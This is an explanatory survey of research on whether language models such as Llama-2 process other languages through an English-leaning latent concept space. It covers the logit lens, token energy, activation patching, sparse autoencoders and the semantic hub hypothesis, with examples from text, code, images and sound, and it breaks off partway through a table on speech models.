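# Shared multilingual representations and latent languages inside language models

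## What is a latent language, and how can anyone look for one?

A latent language is the language that a language model's internal states appear to be in while the model processes a prompt, according to some method of reading those states. It can differ from the languages of both the prompt and the answer. The idea drew attention because most large language models learn mainly from English text, and it is not obvious how they still answer well in many other languages. For example, the training text of Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, is 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, yet Llama-2 can translate into Chinese and complete Chinese sentences.

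Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied this question with a simple prompt that contains no English. It lists four French words, each with its Chinese translation: "vertu" and 德, "siège" and 座, "neige" and 雪, "montagne" and 山. It then gives "fleur", the French for flower, and stops where the Chinese translation should start. Llama-2 correctly continues with 花.

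### Three accounts of what happens inside

A model might have separate machinery for each language. It would translate French "fleur" to 花 through parts of the network that handle French and Chinese, and German "Blume" to 花 through other parts. If so, the internal states for "fleur" and "Blume" should be no more alike than those for two unrelated words. Copying a state from a German prompt into a French one should spoil the answer, and a skill learned in French should not carry over to other languages.

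The popular idea is that the model translates "fleur" into English, works in English and translates the result into Chinese. English would be a pivot, an intermediate language through which everything passes. Wendler and colleagues note that explicitly instructing a model to translate its prompt into English first can improve its answers. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) argues for a hidden version of this process, in which models make decisions about meaning in English whatever the language of the prompt. If so, the word "flower" should appear partway through the network. Taken strictly, this account also predicts that some distinctions in meaning would be lost. French has "fleuve" for a river that reaches the sea and "rivière" for one that joins another river, while everyday English has only "river". A middle stage that held only the English word could not distinguish the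 two.

The middle stage could also belong to no language. Early layers would turn the French word into a concept, middle layers would process the concept, and the last layers would turn it into a Chinese word. If so, French, German and Russian prompts about flowers should produce nearly the same middle state, and a state copied from one prompt should work in another. A researcher should also be able to change the language of the answer without changing the concept.

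The shared-concept account can also predict an English "flower" in the middle layers. If a model learned its concepts mostly from English text, its state for the concept may lie nearer to the English word than to the Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues favour this kind of reading, in which concepts lean towards English. An English word in the middle layers is therefore evidence against fully separate machinery for each language, but it does not show whether the model uses an English pivot or a shared concept. A single model could also mix the two. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* reports an English-first pattern for content words but not for grammatical words.

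### From prompt to prediction

A model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Many Chinese characters and common English words are single tokens, while words in other languages often break into several. Of the words that Wendler and colleagues tested, 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words were single tokens.

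The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2, and passes it through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector:

hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ

Here hⱼ is the hidden state, the model's vector at one token position after layer j. The update fⱼ depends on the hidden states at that position and all earlier ones. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Each layer adds its update to the vector, so the hidden state is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

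After the last layer the model has to turn the vector at the final position into a prediction. It rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix U with one row of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A token gets a high score when the hidden state points in much the same direction as that token's row. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to each score and dividing by the total:

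p = softmax(Uh)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 5 for 花, 2 for "flower" and 0 for "fleur". Softmax would give 花 about 95%, "flower" about 5% and "fleur" less than 1%.

The intermediate vectors in this arithmetic are not labeled as French or English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, therefore treat the latent language Z as an unobserved variable. They estimate the probability that Z is language ℓ given the hidden state h, written q(ℓ) ≈ Pr(Z = ℓ | h). Nobody can check this estimate against a true value of Z, and different methods give different answers for the same hidden states.

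### Reading hidden states

The simplest method is to apply the unembedding before the last layer. A hidden state from layer 15 has the same length as one from the last layer, so a researcher can compute softmax(Uh) on it and see which tokens already have high probability. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and named it the logit lens, after "logits", the usual word for the raw scores. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the predictions from earlier layers were mostly wrong but often sensible. After the words "GPT-3, an", for example, they included "enormous" and "massive". On the "fleur" prompt, the lens shows "flower" in Llama-2's middle layers and 花 at the end.

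Such a reading shows only that the state scores higher against the row for "flower" than against the other rows. The state may hold much more in directions that barely affect the token scores, and the lens can't detect what those directions hold. The lens also assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds this assumption reasonable in late layers and increasingly poor in earlier ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to give plausible predictions at all for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and adds a trained correction for each layer.

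Similarity measures compare hidden states directly, without translating them into words. A researcher feeds the model a sentence and its translation, often averages the hidden states over each sentence, and checks whether the two results are closer together than those for unrelated sentences. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) begins with a comparison of this kind and finds that inputs with the same meaning lie close together in intermediate layers. A common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares whole sets of sentences. It is high when the pattern of similarities among many English sentences matches the pattern among their translations. A shared concept space would produce high similarity, but a high CKA score does not establish that one exists, because CKA ignores rotation. Two languages can score high while their states point in quite different directions, so a later layer that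 can use one language's states might be unable to use the other's.

A finer method breaks hidden states into features. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the model's activity that responds to one recognisable property, such as flowers, the past tense or French text. Sparse autoencoders find features by learning to approximate each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) uses dictionaries of between 8,192 and 12,288 entries. An encoder scores every entry, keeps the 128 highest scores and sets any negative ones to zero. A decoder then adds up the dictionary vectors, each multiplied by its score, and training pushes the sum towards the original hidden state.

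To compare French and Chinese, a researcher runs the same text through the model in both languages and divides the number of features active on both versions by the number active on at least one. This ratio is called intersection over union. A feature that responds to flowers in many languages is language-agnostic, while one that is active mainly on French is language-specific. The counts depend on the dictionary, and a different training run or objective can produce a different dictionary.

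A sparse autoencoder of this kind describes one layer at a time. Cross-layer transcoders approximate the model's feed-forward parts with sparse features that read from the residual stream at one layer and write to later ones. Researchers can then trace which features influenced which others on a given prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* for models that they had trained on different mixtures of languages. Unlike a lens or similarity score, an attribution graph can suggest a whole route from "fleur" to 花. But because the transcoder only approximates the model, the route is a hypothesis until someone tests it in the model itself.

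### Observing a state and showing that the model uses it

A hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the model's output. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can identify the language from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hidden states with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. The classifier would be just as accurate if later layers didn't use that information. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to similarity scores, classifiers and the logit lens. To find out what information a model uses, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see how the output changes.

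Their method is activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They give the model a source prompt that asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and a target prompt that asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". At a chosen layer, they copy the hidden state at the last token of the source run to the last token of the target run, then let the target run finish. If the answer is still the Chinese word for "lemon", the copied state did not yet contain anything that decides the answer. If the answer is the Italian word for "lemon", the state contained the output language but not the concept. The Italian word for "book" means it contained both, and the Chinese word for "book" means it contained only the concept. Repeating this at every layer shows where each piece of information takes effect.

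A patch moves everything in the hidden state at once, so the researcher has to choose the two prompts carefully to know what caused the change. If nothing changes, the relevant information may be at another token position.

Steering makes a smaller change. The researcher adds a vector v to the hidden state, giving h + αv, where v stands for a concept or a language and α sets the strength. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a related swap in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asked to think of a sport and then name it, the model was about to answer "Soccer". The experimenters replaced the soccer component of its hidden states with an equal amount of rugby, and the model answered "Rugby". Results like this show that a direction can control the output, but not quite that the model relies on that direction without intervention, since a strong enough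 push may work through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Comparisons with random vectors help to rule that out.

Features can look similar across languages without being interchangeable when the model uses them. Bogdanov and Huang had five small models solve school mathematics problems in six languages. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the hidden states, and a second one with an extra objective that rewards similar features for the same problem in any language. For features active in both languages of a pair, they replaced one language's values with the other's and measured how much the model's next prediction changed. In Gemma-3-4B, the second autoencoder's features were much more alike across languages, but swapping them changed the prediction more per feature at all 16 layers tested. In the two Qwen3 models, greater similarity did go with easier swapping at every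 layer, so similarity scores alone could not have distinguished the two cases.

More recent work tends to use both kinds of method. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) runs the logit lens and patching on the same prompts and gets largely the same result from each. English and the Latin script become more prominent from layer 16, while Cyrillic and Chinese characters do so only from layer 24.

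### Translation systems and multilingual BERT

The shared-concept account has a long history in machine translation, where researchers call the common middle stage an interlingua. They planned to convert any source text into the interlingua and generate any target language from it. An interlingua proved too hard to build, and most practical systems handled one pair of languages at a time, often translating through English when they lacked a direct pair. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, instead trained one network on several pairs, with a marker at the start of the input naming the target language. A network trained on Portuguese and Spanish only in combination with English could then translate Portuguese directly into Spanish. It scored 24.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 30.91 for translating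 into English first and then into Spanish. For Spanish into Japanese, a larger network scored 9.14, against 18.00 for going through English.

The team also looked at the internal vectors for 74 sentences, each in English, Japanese and Korean, and found that they clustered by meaning regardless of language. Vectors in the Portuguese–Spanish network clustered less consistently. Many of its translations for the untrained pair fell in a separate region, and those tended to be worse. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) later built the shared stage into the network deliberately.

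Translation systems learn from translated sentences, which might push them to represent different languages in similar ways. Multilingual BERT, a Google model, learned without translations, by filling in missing words in Wikipedia text from 104 languages. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) trained it to label parts of speech in Urdu and tested it on Hindi, which uses a different script. It labelled 91% of the words correctly. When trained on English and tested on Japanese, it labelled only 49% correctly, perhaps because the two languages differ in word order. Pires and colleagues suggested that strings common to many languages, such as numbers, had led the model to represent the languages similarly.

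Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested that explanation by training models on two languages that shared no tokens. Accuracy in the second language fell by only about a point on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Sharing layers mattered far more. When each language had its own embeddings and its own first six of eight layers, transfer from English to Russian and Chinese dropped to roughly chance.

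In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) located the sharing between languages in multilingual BERT by resetting some of its layers to random values before training it to parse English sentences. When they reset layers 1 and 2, the model's score on English fell by about one point, and its average score on other languages fell by almost 16. Resetting the top two layers barely lowered either score. They concluded that the lower layers align the languages and the upper layers carry out the task without regard to language.

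However, the labels in their tasks were the same in every language, so the upper layers never had to return to French or Chinese, as they must when a model writes text in those languages. Pires and colleagues had already seen a hint of this return. When they used hidden states to match sentences with their translations, accuracy fell in the last few layers, perhaps because predicting a missing word requires language-specific information.

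## What does the logit lens show inside Llama-2?

Unlike multilingual BERT in the parsing and tagging experiments, Llama-2 has to produce a word in a particular language. A researcher can therefore follow a prompt through the layers and see when the right language appears and whether another one appears first. As far as Wendler and colleagues knew, nobody had tested whether a large language model uses an internal pivot language.

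The experiments used all three sizes of Llama-2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively. Only 0.13% of the training text was Chinese, but that is still about 2.6 billion of the two trillion tokens Meta trained the models on.

### Prompts with one right answer

The logit lens gives probabilities for tokens, but tokens aren't labeled by language. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German text. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts whose next word is obvious and belongs to only one language.

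The researchers used three tasks. The translation task uses prompts like the "fleur" one. The repetition task has the same layout, but both columns are in the same language, so the model only has to copy 花. In the cloze task, the model sees two solved examples and then fills a gap in a sentence. One sentence describes something that grows in gardens and that people often give as a gift, and the answer is again "flower". GPT-4 wrote the cloze sentences in English, and the researchers translated them into the other languages.

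To choose the words, the team searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and whose English translations are also single tokens. This gave 139 words, mostly nouns. The probability of each language is then the probability of one token, such as 花 for Chinese and "flower" for English. The two probabilities need not add up to 100%, because other tokens can have some probability too.

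They also tested 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of these break into several tokens, so the team added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. For English "flower", those tokens include "f", "fl" and "flow". To avoid ambiguity, the team dropped words whose first token also begins the English translation, as "photo" does for French "photographier" and English "photograph".

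They then applied the lens after every layer, at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to predict the answer. They chose not to use the tuned lens because its corrections are trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, and here that output is Chinese. A tuned lens might turn an English-like state into a Chinese prediction and hide what they were looking for.

### From no language to English to Chinese

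The clearest results come from the 70B model on 353 prompts that ask for a Chinese translation of a German, French or Russian word. In layers 1 to 40, the lens gives no noticeable probability to the Chinese word or its English equivalent, and spreads its probability over almost the whole vocabulary. Entropy, which measures this spread, is about 14 bits in these layers, as uncertain as a choice among about 16,000 equally likely tokens. The maximum for the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is about 15 bits.

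Around the middle of the network, the entropy drops sharply to between 1 and 2 bits, equivalent to choosing among two to four equally likely tokens. The probability of the English word rises at the same time, and English is the most probable language from layer 41 to layer 70. The probability of the source-language word remains negligible throughout.

Chinese becomes gradually more likely during the English phase and takes over in layers 71 to 80. These boundaries are approximate. Robert West, one of the researchers, puts the change slightly later, saying in *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, a news article from their university, EPFL, that Chinese is more likely than English only in the last four to five layers.

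The 7B and 13B models go through the same stages in the same order, and so do all three models on the Chinese cloze task. German, French and Russian answers also come after an English phase.

Wendler and colleagues also drew a map of the 70B model's German-to-Chinese translations, placing each hidden state near the tokens it makes likely. English words formed one cluster and Chinese words another, and each prompt's path passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. The map suggests that the middle states favour English words in general, not just the correct one. However, it uses the same lens probabilities, so it is not separate evidence for an English phase.

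### Why is Chinese repetition different?

In the repetition task, the English phase is weaker for German, French and Russian but doesn't disappear, even though copying a word requires no translation. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may have to infer from the examples that the task is copying, and that this inference also happens in the part of the network that is biased towards English.

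Chinese is the exception, because when the model copies a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese token rises together with that of the English one, or even faster. The researchers think tokenization may be the reason. They had chosen only single-token Chinese words, while just over half of the French words and far fewer of the Russian ones were single tokens. The model may pass through English more briefly when its vocabulary has a single token for the answer.

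Their own check on Estonian fits this explanation poorly. Only one of the 99 Estonian words tested is a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary. Yet when the 7B model copies Estonian words, Estonian overtakes English in the intermediate layers, much as Chinese does. The Chinese translation and cloze tasks also have single-token answers, and there English clearly comes first. Single-token answers are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for skipping the English phase. Bayazit and colleagues point out that a model can copy a word's form straight from the prompt, which may explain why the repetition task differs from the other two. But the model can also copy German and Russian words this way, so copying doesn't explain why Chinese and Estonian stand out.

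### How much of a hidden state concerns the next word?

The lens shows which tokens a hidden state makes likely, but not how much of the state contributes to those predictions. Wendler and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call token energy.

In the 70B model, a hidden state and a token's row in the unembedding are both lists of 8,192 numbers, so one can measure the angle between them. The cosine of the angle is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, in which case the token's score is zero. Token energy E compares how closely a hidden state h lines up with the tokens and how closely the tokens line up with one another:

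E(h)² = [average of cos²(h, uₜ) over all tokens t] / [average of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) over all pairs of tokens s, t]

Here uₜ is the row for token t. A hidden state that pointed in the direction of a typical token would have an energy of about 100%. In the 70B model, the energy stays at about 20% until around layer 70 and rises to about 30% as Chinese becomes dominant. The formula gives the square of E, so an energy of 20% means the average squared cosine is only 4% of its value for a typical token, and an energy of 30% means it is 9%.

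Such low values are possible only because the token vectors lie more in some directions than others. If they were spread evenly over all directions, every hidden state would have an energy of 100%. A quarter of the principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the token vectors vary most) account for half of the total variance. The token vectors vary less in the rest of the space, so a state can change a lot there with little effect on the scores.

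A state this far from the tokens can still strongly favour "flower" because hidden states are long. After rescaling, each one has a length of about 90, while a token vector has a length of about 1.5. A token's score is the product of the two lengths and the cosine, so a cosine of only 0.1, which is an angle of 84 degrees, gives a score of nearly 14. If every other token scored 0, softmax would give this one more than 95% of the probability, so a small part of the hidden state is enough to determine what the lens shows.

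### Concepts that lean towards English

Wendler and colleagues infer that most of a middle-layer state would not affect the output if the model had to answer from that layer. That part could hold the context, the language of the answer, or details of meaning that no single word captures. They therefore doubt that the state simply represents an English word, and propose that the model works in a concept space.

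On this account, the first half of the layers combines pieces of words and builds up their meaning. The states don't yet represent the next word, so the lens shows nothing meaningful. The middle layers hold the concept of a flower, which is near the word for it in every language but nearest to the English one. The last layers turn the concept into a word of the target language and discard information not needed to predict the next token, which would explain why token energy rises at the end. Wendler and colleagues say English could still be called a pivot, but "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

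A small example with invented numbers shows how English can lead when nothing has been translated. Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers. The first stands for language, with English on the negative side and Chinese on the positive side. The second stands for the concept of a flower. The two tokens have these vectors:

"flower" = (−0.4, 0.9)

花 = (0.8, 0.6)

The English word has the larger concept component, 0.9 against 0.6. This is the lean towards English.

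A middle-layer state of (0, 1) would contain the concept but no language. A token's score is found by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the state and adding the results. "Flower" scores 0 × (−0.4) + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and 花 scores 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. If these were the only two tokens, softmax would give "flower" 57%. The lens would show English, although the state has no English component.

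A later layer then adds 1 to the language component, and the state becomes (1, 1). Now "flower" scores −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5 and 花 scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so 花 gets 71% of the probability. The concept component stays at 1. The two words tie when the language component reaches 0.25, so a smaller increase would also have changed the language to Chinese.

The lens can't distinguish an English translation from the pure concept, because English can score highest for both. In the same example, suppose that the model had translated "fleur" into English, so that its state was exactly the vector for "flower", (−0.4, 0.9). The scores would be 0.97 for "flower" and 0.22 for 花.

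Token energy does not separate the two cases either. To see this, add a third number for everything else that a state may hold, and let both tokens have 0 there. The scores stay the same, but the energy changes:

| State | What it contains | Token energy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | the concept alone | 107% |
| (−0.4, 0.9, 0) | the English word alone | 100% |
| (0, 1, 5) | the concept and much else | 21% |
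| (−0.4, 0.9, 5) | the English word and much else | 19% |
| (1, 1, 5) | the concept, the output language and much else | 28% |

An energy of about 20% is therefore expected whether the state contains a concept or an English word, as long as it also contains a lot of other information. The low energy in Llama-2 counts against the strict pivot account, in which only the English word passes through the middle layers, but it does not show that the English word is absent. The last row also suggests another possible reason for the rise at the end, since adding the output language raises the energy from 21% to 28% even though the state has discarded nothing.

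Some of what the logit lens misses in Llama-2 may help to run the attention mechanism rather than represent concepts. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found that the directions that contribute least to the vocabulary matrices are responsible for attention sinking, in which many positions in a text attend to the same few tokens. As long as attention sinking still worked, Cancedda could suppress sizeable parts of the other directions and the model still predicted text well.

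The measurements fit both the concept-space account and a looser form of the English pivot. To choose between them, researchers have to intervene in the model, as Dumas and colleagues, including all four of the original researchers, later did with activation patching.

### Single words in short prompts

Wendler and colleagues describe their tasks as toy-like. A fixed list of examples followed by one missing word is much easier to measure than ordinary writing but quite unlike it, so the model may handle a whole Chinese paragraph differently from a row in a word list.

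The experiment also used only words with a direct English equivalent, so it does not test distinctions that English lacks, such as the one between "fleuve" and "rivière". The cloze sentences began as English sentences too, so they might describe things in a more English way than a Chinese writer would.

The logit lens can reveal little when a model is very weak in a language, as Llama-2-7B is in Estonian. The model passes through an English phase when it translates into Estonian, but it gets fewer answers right than in the other languages. It gets none right on the Estonian cloze task, so the logit lens can't show how it reaches a correct answer there.

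The experiment also doesn't show whether the lean towards English affects what Llama-2 writes. West proposes giving models the kinds of behavioural tests that psychologists give people, in several languages, and comparing the results. He is more confident that translating text into English for a model and translating the answer back would lose whatever English can't express.

The main results come from one family of models, but Wendler and colleagues found the same pattern in a first check on Mistral-7B, an English-centred model from the French company Mistral AI. In *Getting More from Less*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) also saw English in Mistral-7B before answers in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. They found no English phase in Qwen1.5, whose training text includes a large share of Chinese. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports a weaker English phase in models with extensive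 Japanese training.

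## Does the pattern hold for other models, and for code, numbers, images and sound?

Llama-2's English phase appeared with single words in fixed lists, so it might have been specific to that task. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Zhaofeng Wu and four colleagues looked for a similar pattern in ordinary Chinese text, in models with other mixtures of training languages, and in inputs other than human language, such as sums, Python programs, photographs and animal sounds. They propose that a model maps all of these into one representation space, the semantic hub, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together.

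The name comes from neuroscience. In 2007 Karalyn Patterson and two colleagues described knowledge in the brain as a hub with spokes. The spokes are regions that store how things look, sound or move, and the hub, in the anterior temporal lobes, combines this information. *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe* gives the example of a flute and a violin, which share few surface features but are close in meaning. The idea grew out of research on semantic dementia, a disease in which people lose their knowledge of concepts, whether they meet them as words, pictures or sounds. Other researchers think the brain has no such hub, and Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) still call the question controversial in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*. The experiments on language models use the idea of a hub but don't depend on whether the brain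 has one.

### Two tests for a shared space

The team turned the idea into two inequalities. Write M(w) for the hidden state that a model has after reading an input w. The first inequality takes an input w₁, an input w₂ of another kind with the same meaning, and an unrelated input u₂ of that other kind:

sim(M(w₁), M(w₂)) > sim(M(w₁), M(u₂))

For example, the state for an English sentence should be more similar to the state for its Chinese translation than to the state for another Chinese sentence. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two states. A cosine means little by itself, because all the states in a layer may point in roughly the same direction, which gives even unrelated sentences a high cosine.

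The second inequality concerns the dominant language. The Chinese phrase 这篇论文太难 means roughly "This paper is so hard to", and it could continue with 写, "write". If English anchors the hub, a middle-layer state should be nearer to the English continuation than to the Chinese one:

sim(M(这篇论文太难), "write") > sim(M(这篇论文太难), 写)

Each continuation is represented by its row in the unembedding matrix, and similarity is now the dot product that gives a token its score. The second inequality therefore holds exactly when the logit lens gives "write" a higher probability than 写. A model can satisfy the first inequality without the second, because representations in a shared space need not be closer to one language's tokens than to another's.

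### Ordinary sentences in English and Chinese

For the first test, the team ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a fairly balanced mixture of languages. The team added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, after each sentence because the models tended to switch to their dominant language once a sentence was complete. They compared the models' states at the last token. In all four models, the states were more similar for translations than for mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The added phrase can't explain the difference, because it also followed the mismatched sentences.

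For the second test, they gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and compared the probability of the next Chinese word with that of its English translation. Before about layer 17, neither word is detectable with the lens above chance. From there to layer 31, the English word is clearly more probable. So the English phase is not just a product of word lists. But they had to drop every position where the next token was not a whole Chinese word with a dictionary translation, so this test, like the one on Llama-2, leaves out concepts that English has no word for.

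A broader measurement avoids translation altogether. It adds up the lens probabilities of all tokens, weighting each by how typical it is of a language z:

Pr(z | h) = Σ Pr(z | w) × p(w | h)

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and p(w | h) is the token's lens probability. The researchers estimated Pr(z | w) from web text, treating all languages as equally likely before seeing the token. If "an" made up 3 of every 1,000 tokens in English text, 1 of every 1,000 in German and none elsewhere, a state that predicted only "an" would count as 75% English and 25% German.

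In a test on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese, English was the most probable language in the intermediate layers of the two Llama models, even for Chinese text, and Chinese led only in the last few layers. In Baichuan-2, Chinese tokens were more probable in the intermediate layers when the text was English, and English led at the end. The architecture therefore gives English no special status, and the latent language depends on the training text.

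BLOOM has no clear latent language. Its intermediate states are mostly nearest to symbols with no obvious meaning, yet it passed the translation test. This suggests that a model can share meanings across languages without tying them to any one language. However, the ordinary logit lens works poorly on BLOOM, which weakens the evidence that it lacks a latent language. This doesn't affect the similarity result, which doesn't use the lens.

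### Sums, programs and meaning structures

The team compared arithmetic expressions such as "5+3" with their English versions, such as "five plus three", and found similar states. This is weak evidence, because the symbol 5 and the word "five" already have similar vectors. A better comparison is between "5+3" and "two plus six", which share only their value. The states for such pairs were still more similar than those for expressions with different values. But this group of pairs also included reordered sums such as "three plus five", so shared numbers may account for some of the effect.

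The second inequality does not really hold for arithmetic. When Llama-3 completes an equation such as "8=5+", the numeral and the English number word have about the same lens probability until around layer 25, after which the numeral becomes more probable. With Chinese text, by contrast, English words are more probable than Chinese ones in the middle layers.

For code, the researchers used 974 short Python programs. At the commas inside lists, such as the one after "2.0" in "[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]", Llama-2's middle layers favour "and", as if continuing an English list, while the last layers favour the token that Python requires. This held on average over 6,923 commas, and "and" scored higher than "or" or "not". The researchers also looked at 540 function arguments. Python's range function, for instance, takes arguments named start, end and step, which a programmer replaces with values. Llama-2's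 states are closer to the argument's name in the early and middle layers, and closer to the value in the last layers.

In the second result, a state close to "start" may reflect knowledge of Python rather than a translation into English, because argument names are part of the code as well as English words. When a program defines its own function, the model has already read the argument names in the program's text.

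The best controls come from formal descriptions of meaning. The sentence "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" has a logical structure that marks Eleanor as the agent, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the thing sold. The sentence and its structure share most of their words, so their states would be similar in any model. The team therefore swapped the names in the structures of 2,233 sentences with two names, so that Evelyn sold the cake to Eleanor, which made the meaning wrong without changing the words. The states for the sentences were still closer to those for the correct structures than to those for the swapped ones, even when the researchers also shuffled the order of the parts. Only BLOOM did little better than chance.

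A finer version of this test gave mixed results. The researchers checked whether, just before a name, the lens ranked the English word for that name's role ("agent", "recipient" or "theme") highest. In Llama-3, "agent" almost always had the highest probability, whatever the role. The correct role ranked highest only after they subtracted each word's average probability. Llama-2 did not show the pattern at all.

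### Images and sound

A vision-language model divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector that goes through the same layers as the text. The team tested two such models, LLaVA and Chameleon, on 1,000 photographs with captions. The states for an image were more similar to those for its own caption than to those for another caption. An audio model, SALMONN, gave the same result for 1,000 ten-second recordings and labels such as "duck quacking". These models have no output tokens for photographs or recordings that could compete with English words the way 写 competes with "write", so the researchers did not test the second inequality.

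When LLaVA processes an image that is entirely red, green, blue or black, applying the lens to each patch in some middle layers gives the right colour word as the nearest token for just over 20% of the patches. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so this is far above chance. The prompt asked for the colour before the image appeared, which may have made colour words in general more likely, but it couldn't have made the right colour more likely than the others.

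For photographs, the lens probabilities in LLaVA matched people's labels for each part of the image much better than they matched random labels. In Chameleon, they matched people's labels better in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Changing the output with English words

The researchers tested whether the models use these similar states by editing the states with vectors derived from English words and checking whether other kinds of output changed.

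To change the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text, they took the difference between Llama-3's middle-layer states for "Good" and "Bad", multiplied it by five and added it while the model continued 1,000 texts in each language. The English words worked about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones, with little loss of fluency. In Llama-2, English words sometimes worked better. For example, they lowered the average sentiment score of Spanish continuations from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish words left it at 0.143. The team used hidden states instead of unembedding rows because the rows for "good" and "bueno" might already be aligned. If they were, an edit made with those rows would not test whether the middle layers share a representation across languages.

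In the arithmetic edit, the model was given "4=1+", which it would normally complete with "3". The researchers added a vector, computed from equations written out in English, that turns "three" into "two". At the right strength, the model wrote "2" and then "+1", keeping the equation true, in more than 90% of the 846 sums. The model could have added "+1" by reading "4=1+2" and completing it like any other unfinished equation, so the result doesn't establish the researchers' view that the edit changed its reasoning. The edits were also made in late layers (25 in Llama-3 and 30 in Llama-2), so they show that an English number vector can control a numeral but are weaker evidence for a hub in the middle layers.

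For code, the team tested 159 calls of the form range(end), which makes Python count up to a given number. They added the difference between the vectors for "start" and "end" at layer 17 of Llama-2, and the model wrote the two-argument form range(0, end) instead in up to 67% of cases.

The image and sound experiments guard against the simpler explanation that the model just repeats the inserted word. The researchers gave Chameleon images with two colours and replaced its states for one colour with a vector for a third. They counted a success only if the model named the new colour and still got the other one right. In the best layer, this worked in more than 80% of 48 cases. They also played animal sounds to SALMONN and asked whether the animal was a mammal. Adding the name of a non-mammal to the states for a mammal's sound made "No" more likely, and the reverse edit made "Yes" more likely.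 The inserted word was neither "Yes" nor "No", so the model had to use it to reach the answer. This is some of the best evidence that the shared states affect the output.

### Models that began as text models

English words can describe the states in LLaVA and SALMONN, which is not very surprising because both were built from text models. Developers often attach a trained image encoder to a trained language model through a small adapter. If the language model stays fixed, the adapter has to produce vectors the language model can already use. In that case, a shared space would show that text models are adaptable, not that learning from several kinds of data leads to a hub.

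Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied adapters of this kind in *LatentLens*. In nine of their 15 models, they trained only the adapter and left the image encoder and language model unchanged. They compared each image patch with a large collection of hidden states from captions. Across all 15 models, a nearby caption word described the patch or its surroundings in 68% of cases, whereas the logit lens gave a relevant word in only 24%. The method worked even with an image encoder that had never learned from text. Alignment with language can therefore arise without training the image encoder and language model together.

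The study also found that patches often resemble text from deeper in the network. Many patches entering the first layer are closest to text states from layers 8 to 16. This may explain why *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), which also kept both networks fixed, found that images matched the language model's features only from about layer 18 of 26. It compared images with features from the same layer, so it could miss a patch that resembled text from a later layer.

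Speech allows a more direct test, because researchers can train the same model with and without starting from a text model. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, did this with Llama-3.2-3B. Their models receive speech as sound tokens and learn only to predict the next token. Some training sequences switch between speech and text mid-sentence, which the researchers call interleaving. In a publicly released model of this type, the lens favours speech tokens in layers 0 to 2, text tokens from there to layer 25, and speech tokens again in the last three layers, much as Llama-2 passes through English.

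The table gives the share of spoken words whose written form appeared among the lens's ten most probable tokens at any layer.

| Starting point | Speech and text, not interleaved | One third of training tokens interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained text model | 3.8% | 48.8% |
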